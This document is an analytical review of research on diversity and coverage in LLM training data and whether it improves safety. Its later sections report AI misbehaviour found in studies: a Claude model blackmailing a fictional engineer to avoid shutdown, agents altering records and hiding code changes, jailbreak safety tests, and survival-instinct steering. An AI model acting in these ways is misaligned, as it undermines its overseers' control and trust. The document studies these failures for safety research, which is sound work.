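A score that predicts performance across existing datasets may stop doing so when a developer selects data to maximise it. In the NovelSum study, one method chose the items with the largest total distance from all the others. Compared with random selection, the sum of distances rose by about a quarter, but the average distance to the nearest neighbour fell by a third, and the effective number of clusters dropped from about 890 to 92. The method had filled the dataset with outliers that resembled one another, so the score rose even though the data became less varied. The resulting models still did well on the benchmarks, so the narrower selection wasn't necessarily harmful.

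NovelSum worked better as a target. Yang and colleagues built a dataset by repeatedly adding the item with the greatest novelty. Over three runs, Llama trained on this dataset scored 6.47 on MT-bench and 78.07 on AlpacaEval, compared with 6.18 and 75.47 for random selection, and beat the other diversity-based methods on both. The dataset covered the pool less evenly than a random one, with fewer effective clusters (about 600). The published selection results cover only Llama, the model on which NovelSum had its highest correlation.

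Jung and colleagues used gradient diversity to decide which new data to keep. Their method, Prismatic Synthesis, groups existing examples by their gradients, generates new examples and keeps only those that fall in sparse clusters. Since a sparse cluster could also contain mistakes, they had a model solve each maths problem three times and required at least two of the answers to match.

The finished maths dataset has about a million problems. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on it averaged 75.3% on seven benchmarks, compared with 72.8% for a similar model trained on solutions from a generator about 20 times larger. These datasets differ in many ways, so a comparison with simpler methods of generating data is more useful. Ordinary prompts and persona prompts both stopped improving the model at around 50,000 to 100,000 items, although personas did best below 5,000. Prismatic Synthesis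 kept improving the model beyond that range. The comparison counts only the items in the finished dataset, so it leaves out the extra items a method has to generate when it rejects many of its outputs.

Selecting part of the data at random can protect against a misleading score. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) scores examples by their estimated benefit to the model. It compared selecting only the highest-scoring examples with filling half of the selection at random. The half-random version did better in three of five instruction-tuning experiments and mostly worse in the other two. This is weak evidence for using exactly half, but a random portion has little downside and keeps some kinds of examples that the score ranks too low.

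## Does wider coverage make a model safer or better aligned?

Most of the benchmarks so far reward helpful answers to ordinary requests. A model can improve on them without getting better at refusing harmful requests, resisting manipulation, judging other models' answers fairly or behaving as intended in unfamiliar situations. There is less evidence on those outcomes, and some of it suggests that more varied data can make a model less safe.

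### Why averages hide rare failures

Suppose one in 1,000 of the bank's customers contacts the assistant while a scammer is coaching them through a transfer, and the assistant always helps send the money. If graders give those answers 0 out of 10 and all the others 9, the average falls only from 9 to 8.991. Most diversity scores would also barely change if the training data lost the few examples that teach the model to stop and ask questions.

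Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, makes the general point that rare events often dominate outcomes, as in the safety of self-driving cars. A request's frequency is an even worse guide to its importance when people try to get around a model's safeguards, because they can keep trying until they find a request that the training missed.

*Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning* comes somewhat closer to measuring rare failures because it also reports results on the worst 10% of test instructions. It selected examples from five instruction datasets by a weighted sum of quality and representativeness (facility location). Compared with selecting on quality alone, this raised the average score given by a reward model by 1.5% overall and by 5.2% on the worst 10%.

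The selections were the same size and came from the same pools, so this is reasonable causal evidence that diversity helps a model's weakest answers. Quality mattered more, though. Averaged over the five datasets, the score on the worst tenth was 2.21 with random selection, 2.83 with quality alone and 2.97 with both. The experiment used the original seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model and tested instruction-following, not safety. In addition, a failure that occurs on one request in 1,000 would make up only 1% of the worst tenth.

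### Feature Activation Coverage

In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to measure only the variety that matters for a particular task. They look for this variety in a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads a text. In the layer they used, Llama 3.1 8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers, few of which mean anything on their own.

A sparse autoencoder translates these numbers into features that are easier to interpret. If x is the list of activations for one token and W is a learned matrix, it calculates

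z = ReLU(xW) and x̂ = zWᵀ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list z gives the strength of each feature, and x̂ is an approximation of x rebuilt from those strengths. Li and colleagues used 65,536 features but allowed only the 20 strongest to be active for each token. They trained on about 711,000 queries to make x̂ as close to x as possible under that limit, which encourages features to specialise. One feature was active for questions about whom to rob, another for requests for help cheating in exams, and another for the word "According".

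Feature Activation Coverage (FAC) takes four steps:

1. For each text, find the highest strength that each feature reaches on any token. The feature is active if this exceeds a threshold, which is zero by default.
2. Have GPT-4o-mini read the ten passages that activate each feature most strongly, summarise them and rate the feature's relevance to the task. Features rated "maybe" or higher stay on the list.
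3. Count the relevant features that at least one text in a reference set activates. These sets came mainly from existing preference datasets.
4. Count the relevant features that the dataset activates, and divide by the number from step 3.

If the reference set activates 400 relevant features and the dataset activates 300 of those and no others, FAC is 75% and 100 features are missing. The list of features comes from real texts, unlike taxonomies that a model generates from a description, although a model is still used to select which features count as relevant.

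The published percentages appear to measure how many of the missing features the new examples added, not how much of the whole reference set the data covers. For toxicity detection, the starting data lacked 214 relevant features, and the reported FAC of 81.78% matches 175 out of 214. The figures for the other tasks fit the same pattern.

To fill a gap, a generator writes a few candidates from the missing feature's description. The autoencoder picks out the candidate that activates the feature most and the one that activates it least. Both go into a new prompt as a good and a bad example, and the generator writes more candidates. The program keeps the strongest of those that activate the feature. For the robbery feature, one result was a question about what to steal from a rich neighbour's house. With this second step, the new toxicity examples activated 81.8% of the missing features, compared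 with 69.6% when the generator had only the description.

### Results on four tasks

Li and colleagues compared their method with seven other ways of generating data, using the same number of examples for each.

| Task and measure | Baseline | Best of the seven other methods | FAC-guided data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection (area under the precision–recall curve) | 39.0 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| Reward modelling (accuracy) | 62.9 | 72.8 | 76.2 |
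| Steering sycophancy (change in accuracy) | 16.7 | 21.3 | 40.7 |
| Steering survival instinct (change in accuracy) | −2.0 | 23.3 | 40.0 |
| Instruction following (length-controlled win rate) | 1.8 | 11.3 | 20.3 |

The method had the best average on every task, but the results are weaker evidence of safe behaviour than a reader might expect from the task names. Toxicity detection trains a classifier to recognise toxic requests, and a model that can do this may still answer them. On that task, the method's lead over the next best was also about as large as the variation between runs. Reward modelling tests whether a model picks the better of two responses, so it is a fair test of how well the model judges responses. On the safety questions in the reward modelling benchmark, the method's accuracy was 75.6%, compared with 70.3% for the next best method and 51.9% for the baseline.

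In the steering tests, the researchers add a fixed direction to the model's activations to make a behaviour stronger or weaker. A high score means they can control sycophancy well, not that the model is less sycophantic by default. These results are also based on very little data, since only five features were missing for sycophancy and seven for survival instinct, and the researchers report keeping just three new examples.

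The correlation that Li and colleagues emphasise, 0.95 (Pearson) and 0.90 (Spearman), is for toxicity detection alone. The other tasks had weaker correlations between FAC and performance:

| Task | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Reward modelling | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Steering sycophancy | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Steering survival instinct | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Instruction following | 0.72 | 0.88 |

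Two experiments provide better evidence than the correlations. In one, the researchers targeted between 30% and 100% of the missing features for toxicity detection while keeping the total at 200 examples. Detection improved as the share rose, so covering more of the missing features probably caused the improvement. In the other, examples aimed at missing relevant features led to a score of 62.6, compared with 50.6 for examples aimed at randomly chosen features. This difference could come from relevance or from filling gaps, because many random features have nothing to do with toxicity. A control that targeted relevant features already in the data would show whether filling gaps matters.

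Li and colleagues also report that a model trained on 2,000 of their examples had a win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 comparable to that of a model trained on 300,000 Magpie examples. They took the Magpie result from the Magpie paper, so the two models had different training procedures. When they ran Magpie's method with an equal number of examples, it had a length-controlled win rate of 6.0%, compared with 20.3% for theirs. Their method is clearly efficient in this test, but the 150-fold reduction in examples leaves out the reference data and the 711,000 queries used to train the autoencoder.

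### What the reference set and the relevance ratings can miss

FAC can't detect a harm that is absent from the reference set. The reference set for toxicity was a 10% sample of HH-RLHF, with 8,637 examples. If none of them involved a coached bank transfer, a dataset could reach 100% coverage without including one. The autoencoder must also have learned a feature that captures the harm. Results also depend on which model supplies the features. Data for Qwen2 7B worked better, by 1.6 to 5.1 points, when the features came from Llama than when they came from Qwen2 itself.

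People confirmed 84% to 86% of the features that GPT-4o-mini had marked as relevant and judged 4% to 6% irrelevant. They didn't check the features it had rejected, so the audit doesn't show how many of those were relevant. For safety, rejecting a relevant feature is probably a more serious error than keeping an irrelevant one, because nobody will generate examples for the rejected feature.

Random labelling errors did limited damage. When Li and colleagues flipped 20% of the relevance labels, the toxicity score fell from 62.6 to 59.7. Consistent errors about one kind of harm could be worse, since they might remove every feature connected with it. A single example that activates a feature is also enough to cover it, and for a chat model that example could be a harmful request followed by a harmful answer.

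### Answers from several source models

A developer might use several generators to get broader data. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested this with the human-written Dolly dataset. They replaced its answers with ones from a Llama model or from a mix of four models of similar size, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on each version. The questions stayed the same, so the experiment varied the source of the answers, not the coverage of requests.

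The main measure of output variety was perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text is to the original model. For the small model, it was 1.30 before fine-tuning, 1.26 after training on one model's answers, 1.38 after training on several models' answers and 2.68 after training on human answers. Using several models therefore prevented the narrowing seen with one model, but recovered only a little of the variety in human text. Differences in meaning, measured by embedding distance, changed less.

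Schaffelder and Gatt tested safety using harmful requests combined with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. A judge model rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness and for quality, and they classed an answer as dangerous if it scored at least 4 on both. About 39% of the small models' answers were dangerous. The version trained on a single model's answers produced 36.3% of the dangerous answers, compared with the 25% expected if the four versions had produced equal shares.

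For the 70-billion-parameter model, the effect depended on the size of the source models. Dangerous answers became less common when a single source was medium rather than small, but more common as the size of the models in a mix increased. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that large models may have different safety policies, which send conflicting signals when their answers are mixed. They didn't test this explanation, and they acknowledge that mixing models also mixes styles and safety training. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of sources affects safety, but not that diversity caused the effect.

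The results on judging are more consistent. The models compared summaries of 100 news articles. The favouritism score is the preference for Llama's own summaries minus the average preference for other writers' summaries, so zero means no favouritism.

| Training data | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.258 | 0.238 |
| One model of the same size | 0.193 | 0.179 |
| Several models of the same size | 0.159 | 0.126 |
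| People | −0.013 | 0.060 |

In the other two comparisons, which trained the larger model on answers from small and large models, using several sources also led to less self-preference than using one. But the larger model was still not an impartial judge, because it strongly preferred machine-written summaries to human ones even after training on human answers.

### Preference pairs from several models

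In preference data, combining sources can do more harm. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train six models of seven or eight billion parameters. Each dataset used the same 10,000 safety-related prompts but took its responses from different sources. The main measure was the share of 100 harmful requests for which GPT-4o gave the model's answer the highest possible harmfulness rating. A second measure counted answers without a stock refusal phrase. The table averages the published results over the six models.

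| How the pairs were made | Rated fully harmful | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of the model's own responses | 14% | 54% |
| Best and worst from a pool of 11 models | 22% | 36% |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 26% | 74% |
| Best and worst from a pool of six similar-sized models | 28% | 63% |
| GPT-4o's response preferred to the model's own | 54% | 77% |
| A larger model's response preferred to the model's own | 55% | 85% |

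When Wang and colleagues built the same kinds of pairs from ordinary prompts, average accuracy on five general benchmarks varied by at most two percentage points for any model. A developer who checked only that average could have missed the safety problem. General ability also changed in ways the average didn't show. When GPT-4o's responses were the preferred ones, one Mistral model scored 0.37 instead of 0.47 on a broad knowledge test, but 0.50 instead of 0.39 on a truthfulness test.

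Since the prompts and the number of pairs were fixed, changing the source of the responses changed the models' safety. But the number of sources doesn't explain the pattern. The pool of 11 models gave safer results on average than the pool of six, and safer results than the model's own responses did by the refusal-phrase measure. That measure is cruder, because an answer can be harmless without containing a stock refusal. Always preferring one model's response to another's worked badly on both measures.

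Wang and colleagues suggest that this pairing gives the model a shortcut. A simple linear classifier could separate GPT-4o's responses from the model's own almost perfectly, and the DPO training loss fell nearly to zero within a few steps. The model may mostly learn to prefer responses because GPT-4o wrote them, however many harms the prompts cover. Pairs in which the model wrote both responses avoid that cue. They also fit the theory that the data should give enough probability to the responses the trained model will produce.

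The shortcut explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. Across models and datasets, safety was best when chosen and rejected responses were moderately easy to separate. The researchers then tried to remove cues from pairs of human-chosen responses and the model's own. The rate of fully harmful answers was 51% originally, 49% after they matched average length, 60% after they removed formatting artefacts and 53% after they matched relevance. None of these cues was the main cause, and nobody has identified the one that is, if there is only one.

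### Training for unfamiliar situations

A developer can't list every situation in which a model might misbehave, so good behaviour has to carry over to situations outside the training data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic worked on this for its Claude models. In earlier tests, Claude 4 had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that this happened largely because nearly all the safety data consisted of chats, whereas in the tests the model worked as an agent that could use tools such as email.

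Their most relevant experiment directly varied the diversity of the training situations. They ran reinforcement learning on an early version of Claude Sonnet 4, using several mixes of harmful requests. Some mixes added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for answering them. With these additions, the model improved faster on tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, by a small but significant margin.

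This is a controlled comparison of actual alignment training, so it is better evidence than a correlation between a diversity score and a benchmark. Its main weakness is that the added material also made the training more like the tests, which involve tools and detailed instructions, so the benefit could have come from that similarity instead of from diversity in general. Kutasov and colleagues also changed tools and system prompts together and didn't calculate a coverage score, so a developer can't use the result to determine how much variety is enough.

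Another set of experiments suggests that explaining the reasons for good behaviour is more efficient than only matching the test situations. The training scenarios closely resembled the tests, in which an AI has a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. Training on about 30 million tokens of good behaviour in these scenarios lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. Both datasets covered essentially the same situations, so the further improvement came from the responses.

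With 85 million tokens of the better responses, the rate fell to about 1%. Three million tokens of a very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice, did equally well. The advice data also did better on a broader set of automated alignment tests, even though a checklist of test-like situations would have given it a very low coverage score. Response quality was essential here too, because the rate was 19% without a final step that rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude.

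Training data that covers the safety tests can make a model look safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios like those in the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone when tested. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. A later post on Anthropic's research blog describes agents that altered records and hid a code change in other simulated workplaces.

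A possible reason is that examples of good behaviour can fit more than one rule. Anthropic's proposal for "model spec midtraining" starts from this idea. It trains the model on varied documents that discuss the principles behind that behaviour, and the reasons for them, before showing it examples. For the bank, this would mean explaining why coached transfers are dangerous as well as adding more examples of them.

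### An experiment that would isolate coverage

None of these studies varied the share of a listed set of alignment situations that was covered, held the number of examples and the quality of the responses fixed, and measured how the model behaved. Li and colleagues came closest on coverage with their 200-example test, but they trained a classifier. The closest on behaviour was the reinforcement learning experiment by Kutasov and colleagues, which had no coverage measure.

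The bank could run a small version by listing 40 kinds of scam and setting 10 aside for testing. It would train separate models on 10, 20 and 30 of the others, using 3,000 examples each and the same model to write every response. If the models trained on more kinds of scam failed less often on the 10 unseen ones, that would be good evidence that coverage itself helps. Comparing two versions of the 10-scam dataset, with and without reasons in the answers, would show whether better responses help more than wider coverage.

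The bank would need about 760 test requests per model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 3% from one of 1%, at the usual 5% significance level. Wang and colleagues used 100 harmful requests per model, which is enough to detect the difference between 14% and 54% but not between two low failure rates.
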